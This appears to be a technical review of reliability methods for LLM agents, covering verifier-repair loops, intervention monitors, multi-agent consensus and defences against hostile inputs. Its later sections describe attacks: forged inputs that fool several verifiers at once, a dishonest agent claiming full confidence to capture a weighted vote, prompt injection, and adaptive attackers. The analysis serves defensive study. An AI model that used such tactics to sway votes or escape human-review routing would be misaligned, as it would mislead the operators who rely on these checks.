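| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Program, "wrong" only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Program, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Resampling, 15 attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Resampling, 25 attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

Self-critique clearly lowered accuracy only in graph colouring. With it, the model solved two fewer problems in the Game of 24 and four fewer in Mystery Blocksworld, but more in Blocksworld. A sound verifier raised accuracy in all four tasks. Taking the most common of 15 answers, without any verifier, gave 4% to 42% accuracy, close to the results for a single answer.

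GPT-4's separate verification results help explain the pattern. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions, so the loop kept sending right answers back for revision. In Blocksworld, it accepted 85% of correct plans and 19% of wrong ones, which was accurate enough to improve the result. When critiquing graph colourings, it also cited connections that didn't exist, and in the Game of 24 it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

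Stechly and colleagues conclude that the detail of the feedback made little difference and that most of the gain came from having many guesses and a sound verifier. This fits the results on three of the tasks, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised success from 60% to 87%, well above either resampling result. Resampling does use fewer prompt tokens, because its prompt stays the same length while the history in a feedback loop grows with every round.

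The resampling results also show that the problems varied in difficulty. If GPT-4 had a 16% chance of solving each graph-colouring problem on each attempt, 15 attempts would have solved 93% of them, but they solved only 40%. GPT-4 probably had almost no chance of solving most of the remaining problems, as with the refund agent's hard complaints. A sound verifier rejects wrong answers to such problems but can't supply the right ones.

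Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, drew the stronger conclusion that language models can't verify plans at all. They argue that models retrieve approximate solutions from memory, so the usual rule that checking is easier than solving may not apply. Later results, such as GPT-5's in the proof-checking test by Pandit and colleagues, make the general claim hard to defend. But it is still true that accepted plans are guaranteed to be correct only if the verifier never accepts wrong ones.

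### Later rounds bring smaller gains

Newer studies also find that gains fade over repeated rounds. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) compared self-correction in free-form and multiple-choice answers. Accuracy rarely rose clearly after the first one or two rounds, regardless of model size or prompt wording. A model might fix one mistake in the first round and introduce another in the third. In free-form answers, early changes were often improvements, but wrong changes later dominated as the model edited too much or drifted from the question.

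Later rounds may correct fewer errors because the easy ones disappear first. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for differences between models. GPT-3.5 reached a correction rate of 68% by the third round, while DeepSeek stayed at 20% after the first. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. A model can often fix a slip by redoing the calculation, whereas an error in setting up the problem requires a new approach. With so few models, the comparison can't rule out other causes. A high correction rate doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, because it doesn't count right answers that revision makes wrong.

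The limit r/(r + d) is therefore only an approximation. If r falls from round to round, accuracy will level off below the limit calculated from the first round, and it may peak and then decline.

### Stopping before repair does harm

VRR-Stop is a method for finding the point at which another repair would do more harm than good. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe a loop with four error rates. The verifier has a false-accept rate and a false-reject rate. The repair step fixes a wrong answer with probability α and breaks a right one with probability β. If b is the probability that the current answer is right, one more repair changes the expected accuracy by

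(1 − b)α − bβ

This is positive only if b is below α/(α + β), the same limit as before. The verifier's errors don't change this limit, but they affect how well the system can estimate b.

To estimate b, VRR-Stop asks the verifier about the same answer eight times and applies Bayes' rule to the number of acceptances. In the main test, the starting accuracy was 70%, the verifier accepted 82% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones, and the threshold for repair was 29%. At these rates, five acceptances out of eight give b = 75%, so the system should keep the answer, while four give b = 27%, so the system should repair it. One vote can change the estimate this much only because the formula treats the eight verdicts as independent. Verdicts from the same model on the same answer often won't be independent, and Wu and colleagues call the assumption a local approximation.

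Wu and colleagues estimate two of the four rates, α and β, from up to 300 labelled pairs of answers before and after a repair. They estimate the verifier's two rates without labels, by assuming that right and wrong answers form two groups with different acceptance rates and finding the rates that best fit the counts. This works only if the two acceptance rates are far enough apart.

VRR-Guard is a fallback for weak verifiers that doesn't use the estimated rates. It keeps the best answer so far and replaces it only if a new answer gets at least five more acceptances, out of a possible eight. An original answer with two acceptances can therefore be replaced only by one with seven or eight, and an original with four or more can never be replaced.

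### Why the gain was 60.6 points

In a stress test on GSM8K maths problems with Qwen2.5-3B, VRR-Stop got 72.2% of answers correct, compared with 11.6% for five fixed rounds of repair. Two features of the test explain most of this 60.6-point gap.

The repair step received a corrupted copy of each problem, while the verifier received the original. One problem involved a charge for every 10 minutes. The first answer, $75, was correct, but the verifier accepted it in only four of eight verdicts. The corrupted copy changed the interval to 17 minutes, and the repair step produced $40, which is wrong for the original problem. The verifier accepted this wrong answer in six of eight verdicts.

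Fixed repair also rewrites every answer five times, even those that passed all of the verifier's eight checks. Under these conditions, the first rewrite has about a 79% chance of making a right answer wrong. A single rewrite reduced accuracy from 70.0% to 24.6%.

More realistic baselines did almost as well as VRR-Stop. Stopping once a majority of the eight verdicts were in favor of the answer gave 69.0% accuracy, and making no repairs gave 70.0%. VRR-Stop's advantage over no repair is 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 4.8, so the test doesn't establish that its repairs helped.

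VRR-Stop also beat the 69.4% reached by a version of itself that used the true error rates. Its estimate of the false-accept rate was 19 points too low, so it gave acceptances too much weight. That probably led to fewer repairs (0.72 per problem, against 0.89 with the true rates), which helped because the repairs were so damaging. Part of the small gain may therefore have come from the estimation error.

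The table shows GSM8K results with and without corrupted copies. The second column gives the verifier's true-accept rate minus its false-accept rate, in percentage points.

| Model and repair prompt | Verifier difference | No repair | Five fixed rounds | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 39 | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, corrupted | 46 | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
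| Qwen2.5-7B, corrupted | 23 | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B, corrupted | 18 | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, corrupted | 3 | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

With the original problem text, five fixed rounds did best. In the first round, repairs broke only 2% of right answers and fixed 42% of wrong ones, so stopping early gave up some of the gain. At these rates, the formula predicts 94% accuracy after five rounds, but actual accuracy reached only 87.5%. By the fifth round, repairs fixed only about 3% of wrong answers.

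Llama's result shows why the fallback is necessary. Its verdicts hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and the label-free method estimated its false-reject rate at 8% when it was actually 61%. VRR-Stop therefore treated rejections as strong evidence of errors and sent many right answers to a harmful repair step. The estimate was less accurate with 300 examples than with 120.

VRR-Guard never scored more than about two points below no repair in the seven settings that Wu and colleagues tested. They chose its five-vote margin using those same settings, so VRR-Guard may do worse on new ones. They also chose between VRR-Stop and VRR-Guard before the tests, using labelled samples, and a system that switches between the two while running remains untested.

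In another experiment, by Wu and colleagues, accuracy rose from 45% to 87% after two repairs, then fell to 12% by the sixth round. The accuracy of fresh answers stayed between 47% and 85% throughout. This is good evidence that repeated rewriting can cause damage that fresh sampling doesn't. But the researchers created the peak by cutting the first answers short and corrupting the repair prompt from the third round on, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary loops peak after two rounds.

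### Feedback from programs

A verifier's feedback can raise r by helping the model find the error. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested this with LLM-Modulo, a design in which a language model proposes plans, which programs then check. If a program finds a fault, the model receives its last plan and a list of errors, such as a flat that requires a longer stay than the traveller has planned. The loop ends when every program accepts the plan or after ten rounds.

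| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o, ten rounds | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed travel plans | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meetings with friends | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Shared calendars | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The programs came from the benchmarks' own evaluation code, so the system had unusually good verifiers. Passing them guarantees only what they check. In the meeting task, the goal is to see as many friends as possible, but the program checks only whether each planned meeting can take place. A plan could pass while leaving out a friend the traveller had time to meet.

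Gundawar and colleagues also compared three kinds of feedback on the calendar task with GPT-4o-mini. Saying only that the proposed time didn't work gave consistently worse results than listing every error, while naming just the first error did about as well as the full list. This supports the Blocksworld exception in the earlier study. Naming one specific error can be enough to improve the next attempt, and listing more may add little.

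More varied attempts also helped. When GPT-4o-mini proposed several calendar solutions in each round, success after ten rounds rose from 61.6% to 87.4%, although this also meant checking many more proposals. On travel plans, removing options the programs had already ruled out raised GPT-4o's success from 21.1% to 36.1%. Removing a ruled-out flat from the prompt prevents the model from choosing it again, whereas a written objection works only if the model follows it.

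### Feedback from models

If the first judgments are too uncertain, LLM-as-an-Improver (Tomihari and Ichikawa's system from the first section) has the model repair the winner and the runner-up, then solve the problem again with a new approach. The original winner stays in the final comparison, so a bad repair does harm only if the verifier prefers it.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, at least one of Gemma's five original candidates was correct for 88.9% of problems, which is the highest accuracy that choosing among them could reach. Selection reached 87.6%, and the improver reached 88.9%. The improver solved some problems that had no correct original but failed on an equal number that had one. Better final selection would therefore have raised its accuracy without generating more candidates.

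It is unclear whether the verifier's feedback produced the recoveries. The experiment had no control that added three fresh candidates without feedback, and one of the three new candidates was written from scratch. New programs also had to compile and pass the public tests before the final comparison, so the system had evidence from outside the model.

In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared ways to help agents in the middle of a task. They took 1,864 runs by Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B on three benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (shopping in a simulated online store) and AppWorld (writing code to operate simulated apps). For each step except the last, they replayed the run up to that step, added one kind of help and let the agent finish, which gave about 82,000 new endings.

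The agent received one of four kinds of help:

- its own reflection on its progress towards the goal
- a critique from a critic that could test the work in a copy of the environment
- the next action, chosen by a stronger model
- advice based on notes about common failures in earlier runs

Every kind of help harmed some successful runs. On AppWorld, help at a random step reduced the completion rate of originally successful runs by up to 14 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen. Part of this drop would have happened without help, because an agent that succeeds once may fail when it repeats the remaining steps. For the same reason, some failed runs would have succeeded on a second try. Intervening once in every run improved Gemma's results on AppWorld but lowered Qwen's by 9.9 points.

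Li and colleagues then trained a monitor called VoS to predict how much an intervention at each step would change the final score. VoS uses 14 uncertainty measures and limits the share of successful runs that it disturbs. It intervenes by giving advice from past failures, which was the most reliable kind of help. Compared with no intervention, it raised scores in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and timing, by 1.0 to 25.9 points and 7.8 on average. When Li and colleagues subtracted the change from rerunning the agent alone, VoS remained the best of the methods tested in 10 of the 12.

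The training target made a large difference when the monitor could look back over a finished run and choose a step to return to. With Gemma on AppWorld, a monitor trained to predict failure raised completion from 69.0% to only 69.3%, while VoS reached 73.4%. The gap was smaller when the monitors had to act during the run, with the failure monitor reaching 72.5% and VoS 73.6%. A high risk of failure doesn't mean that help will be useful, because the run may already be unrecoverable.

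In the Gemma runs that help could save, help was most effective around the middle, but the first error a judge identified usually came in the last third. A rule that sends an agent back to its first visible error may therefore send it back too late, after it has made the choices that led to the error.

Extra interventions added little. In AppWorld runs with Gemma that allowed up to five interventions, a single one achieved at least 70% of the best gain for every method that improved results. Training VoS requires rerunning an agent from every step of many past runs, and Li and colleagues had to repeat this for each benchmark, agent and kind of help.

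## Reliability when inputs or other agents are hostile

The error rates in earlier sections come mostly from tasks in which nobody was trying to get a wrong proposal accepted. An attacker who controls part of what an agent reads can make the proposer and the verifier confidently wrong at the same time, so low entropy no longer indicates that a proposal is safe.

Suppose a customer sends the refund agent a forged receipt. The proposer and three verifiers all read it, and each verifier assigns 95% probability to "right" and 5% to "wrong amount". The entropy of each verifier's distribution is only 0.20 nats, so the agent pays the refund without re-querying. The verifiers' errors may be independent on ordinary refunds, but here the forged receipt leads all three to make the same error.

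A few forged receipts that fool every verifier can cause most of the losses. When the verifiers' errors are independent, the unanimous jury from the first section accepts 73% of correct proposals and 6.4% of wrong ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 proposals, 700 are correct, 270 contain ordinary errors and 30 rely on forged receipts that fool all three verifiers. The jury accepts about 510 correct refunds, 17 ordinary errors and all 30 forgeries. The forgeries make up a tenth of the wrong proposals but nearly two-thirds of the wrong payments. A program that searches the payment log could catch them, as long as the customer can't change the log.

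### Votes weighted by confidence

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers to agree on a correct decision even if some members fail in arbitrary ways, including by sending false messages. Classical protocols guarantee this only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty, so a group of seven can tolerate two.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, report results far beyond this limit with CP-WBFT, a method that gives confident agents more influence. It measures confidence in one of two ways:

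- **Stated confidence:** The agent gives a number from 0 to 1 with its answer. The prompt explains what each fifth of the scale means.
- **Internal confidence:** A small classifier reads the model's internal activations, averaged over the answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The classifier learns from answers with known outcomes.

In CP-WBFT, each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and the number of supporters matters only in a tie. If two agents answer "1" with confidence 0.4 and 0.6 and a third answers "2" with confidence 0.8, the group picks "2". Like FinDet's inverse-entropy weights, this method lets one confident answer outweigh many less confident ones, although it doesn't calculate entropy.

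Zheng and colleagues tested six network shapes, each with seven agents, of which six were labelled malicious. In a complete network, every agent sees every other agent's answer. In a star, the other agents connect only to the one at the centre, which can be malicious or honest. The tasks were ten maths questions from GSM8K and ten questions from XSTest, which tests whether a model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous. The table shows the share of agents with the right answer before and after they exchanged answers.

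| Network | Maths, stated | Safety, stated | Both tasks, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70% → 90% | 26% → 30% | 14% → 100% |
| Star, honest centre | 61% → 100% | 21% → 43% | 14% → 100% |
| Random | 64% → 91% | 24% → 23% | 14% → 57% |
| Layered | 66% → 79% | 30% → 36% | 14% → 57% |
| Tree | 59% → 73% | 20% → 9% | 14% → 57% |
| Chain | 70% → 81% | 31% → 31% | 14% → 43% |
| Star, malicious centre | 67% → 69% | 17% → 4% | 14% → 29% |

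With internal confidence, the group's verdict was right on all ten questions in every network. With stated confidence, it was right on nine or ten maths questions but only two to four safety questions.

However, the "malicious" agents are only weaker models, and they don't adapt to the weighting. They run on GPT-3.5-turbo when the honest agent runs on GPT-4o-mini, and on Llama 3 8B when it runs on Llama 3.1 8B. The extended version, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), uses prompts that request an honest assessment of confidence. In the complete network, 49 of the agents' 70 answers to the maths questions were right before any exchange. Only 10 of the 70 came from the honest agent, so the malicious agents got at least 39 of their 60 right.

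The results with internal confidence rest on even less evidence. Zheng and colleagues chose questions that separate strong models from weak ones, and exactly one of the seven agents started with the right answer. If the classifier always gives that agent the highest score, its answer spreads to its direct neighbours, and the reported percentages are the share of agents who then hold it. In a chain, for example, the honest agent and its two neighbours make three out of seven, or 43%. This would explain why both tasks gave identical figures. The extended version also reports perfect group verdicts with 14 malicious agents out of 15, but again on only ten questions per task. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%.

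These results therefore don't show that CP-WBFT exceeds the classical limit, which covers faulty members that behave in any way at all.

### One dishonest agent

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested CP-WBFT against an agent that lies about its confidence. Six of the seven agents were honest, although two of those used a weaker model. The seventh repeated answers from a weak model and always claimed full confidence. In a complete network, after the agents exchanged answers, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% on 30 commonsense questions and from 52.7% to 42.3% on 100 maths problems. A classical protocol would tolerate two dishonest agents out of seven.

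Lee and colleagues propose an alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), which ignores reported confidence. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself and discards up to three that score below its own, starting with the lowest. It then revises its answer using the rest. After six rounds in the same network, average accuracy was unchanged at 69.5% on the commonsense questions and had risen from 53.7% to 54.1% on the maths problems.

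SAC also lost less accuracy than CP-WBFT with a much newer model. Four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents solved every problem in HMMT-25, a set of competition maths problems, before they exchanged answers with three dishonest agents. Their accuracy then fell to 93% with SAC and 10% with CP-WBFT. With small Qwen models on 500 maths problems, however, SAC raised the accuracy of the stronger honest agents from 68% to 72% and that of the weaker ones from 42% to 55%, despite one dishonest neighbour.

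SAC's protection depends on how well each agent judges answers. Lee and colleagues prove that if a reliable agent has at most three faulty neighbours, every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But a wrong answer can also score highly. Models often accept their own mistakes, so an agent that is overconfident in its own wrong answer may discard correct answers from its neighbours.

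### Limiting the damage from one verifier

A limit on weights offers some protection regardless of what a hostile verifier reports. Suppose f of n verifiers are hostile, all the honest ones vote for the same verdict, and no verifier can have more than c times the weight of another. In the worst case, the hostile verifiers get the highest weight and the honest ones get the lowest. The honest verifiers still win if n − f > cf, which gives

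f < n / (1 + c)

With equal weights, the ratio c of the largest possible weight to the smallest is 1, and a panel of seven can withstand three hostile verifiers. The weight 1/(H + 1) from the third section limits c to about 2.4 when there are four possible verdicts, so the panel can withstand only two. FinDet's weight has almost no limit, so a single hostile verifier can decide a weighted vote. Limiting the weights doesn't help if a forged receipt misleads the honest verifiers too.

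### Refusing suspicious inputs

Some hostile inputs make a model less certain, which gives the agent a chance to refuse them. Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, combine three defences for Llama 3 8B:

- An entropy-based model refuses an input if the entropy of its first output token is above a threshold.
- A model trained to say "I don't know" answers, then reports whether it is sure.
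- A geometric model removes the dominant direction from its internal representation of the input, to make small changes to the text less disruptive. It never refuses.

The more accurate of two hybrid versions uses a small neural network to choose among the three models' responses, based on 31 features of the input and the models. The tests covered fact-checking (FEVER), questions that require several facts (HotpotQA), common sense (CSQA) and social situations (SIQA). The attacks changed letters or words in ways meant to preserve the meaning. The table shows accuracy under attack, counting only the inputs that each system answered.

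| System | FEVER | HotpotQA | CSQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24.5% | 51.0% | 48.0% | 40.6% |
| Entropy-based | 58.1% | 59.9% | 62.9% | 61.5% |
| "I don't know" | 63.5% | 56.9% | 68.6% | 62.6% |
| Geometric | 76.3% | 76.3% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Hybrid | 89.4% | 79.9% | 87.2% | 94.1% |
| Share refused by hybrid | 81.1% | 90.0% | 86.5% | 96.8% |

The hybrid is more accurate than the entropy-based model by 20 to 33 points, the "I don't know" model by 19 to 32 and the geometric model by 4 to 19. But it achieves this by refusing most attacked inputs. Out of 1,000 attacked SIQA questions, the hybrid would answer about 32 and get 30 right. The geometric model would answer all of them and get 755 right and 245 wrong. The hybrid is therefore the better choice only if wrong answers would do serious harm or a person can deal with the refusals.

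On unaltered inputs, the hybrid refused 14% of FEVER questions, 22% of HotpotQA questions and less than 1% of the others, so it usually distinguished attacked inputs from ordinary ones. However, one of its features measures how much the attacked input differs in meaning from the original, which a deployed agent under attack wouldn't see. Abouzaid and colleagues don't report results without this feature, so the hybrid may be less accurate in practice.

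Entropy alone was an unreliable warning sign. The attack type that raised entropy least, by 0.12 on average, made the undefended model wrong on 88% of FEVER inputs. The type that raised it most, by 0.55, succeeded on only 65%.

Abouzaid and colleagues also tested the hybrid on prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that a model reads. The hybrid refused 90% of these attacks, compared with 41% for ProtectAI v1, a detector designed for them. Overall accuracy was similar, at 82.7% and 81.5%, which suggests that the hybrid also refused more harmless prompts.

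### Stable routing and correct decisions

An attacker may also try to influence which cases reach a human reviewer. *Stable Decision Routing in Agentic Financial AI via Self-Reported Uncertainty Signals*, presented at an ICLR 2026 event, tests a system that uses a language model's stated uncertainty to decide whether a credit application goes to a person. The study applied four types of perturbation, ranging from weak to adversarial, to 300 synthetic applications and measured how often the routing changed.

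The model-based rule changed its routing decisions 69% less often than heuristic baselines did at comparable review rates. For example, if a baseline rerouted 20% of the altered applications, the model-based rule would reroute about 6%.

Routing can be stable without being correct. Suppose a bank reviews every application with an even file number. Changes to the applicant's details would never affect the routing, but the reviewers would find wrong decisions no more often than by picking applications at random. Some changes should also affect the routing, since an application altered to show a much lower income may now need a review. The credit study's method requires no correct labels, and its stated goal is a controllable handoff to people, not calibration.

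In *SELENE* (Verma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), several models debate doubtful questions, then a judge scores each answer three times with reworded evidence. On the reading-comprehension benchmark BoolQ, stability, defined as one minus the variance of the scores, was 0.93, compared with 0.84 for an earlier debate method. Accuracy was only slightly higher, at 84.9% compared with 83.8%. SELENE is supposed to give unstable scores less weight, but its published formula applies the same variance to all three scores for an answer, so the weights cancel out and leave a plain average.

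*CredWise* (2026), a paper on a credit-risk system, cites a study by Tiwari (2026) in which high internal consistency among model judges did not necessarily mean agreement with human ratings.

Researchers can test whether routing is correct only if they know which cases needed review. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measures the share of errors that reach reviewers in ordinary financial question answering. When reviewers checked 20% of the answers, a classifier that read Gemma-2-9B's internal activations caught 12 percentage points more of the errors than P(True) did. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) measures correctness under controlled perturbations by running five models on 400 healthcare episodes and counting missed escalations, the cases that should have gone to a person but didn't. An agent that consistently failed to escalate the same urgent case would look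 stable in the credit study but score badly in the healthcare one.

### An attacker who knows the fusion rule

None of the tests of CP-WBFT, SAC and the hybrid defence includes an attacker who knows how the whole system combines its signals and adapts to its responses. The dishonest agent in the study by Lee and colleagues comes closest, because its false confidence exploits CP-WBFT's weighting, but it behaves the same way against SAC, which ignores reported confidence by design. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of adversarial behaviour, and Abouzaid and colleagues leave attacks on their full system to future work. FinDet uses misleading prompts, but these are fixed hints that its designers wrote to measure uncertainty.

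These tests also don't measure what happens when an agent re-queries a hostile proposer, which gets another chance after each rejection. If a verifier accepts 40% of wrong proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of three wrong proposals is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Operators therefore need to measure false accepts per task as well as per proposal, using attacks that adapt to the weights, the thresholds and the limit on re-queries.
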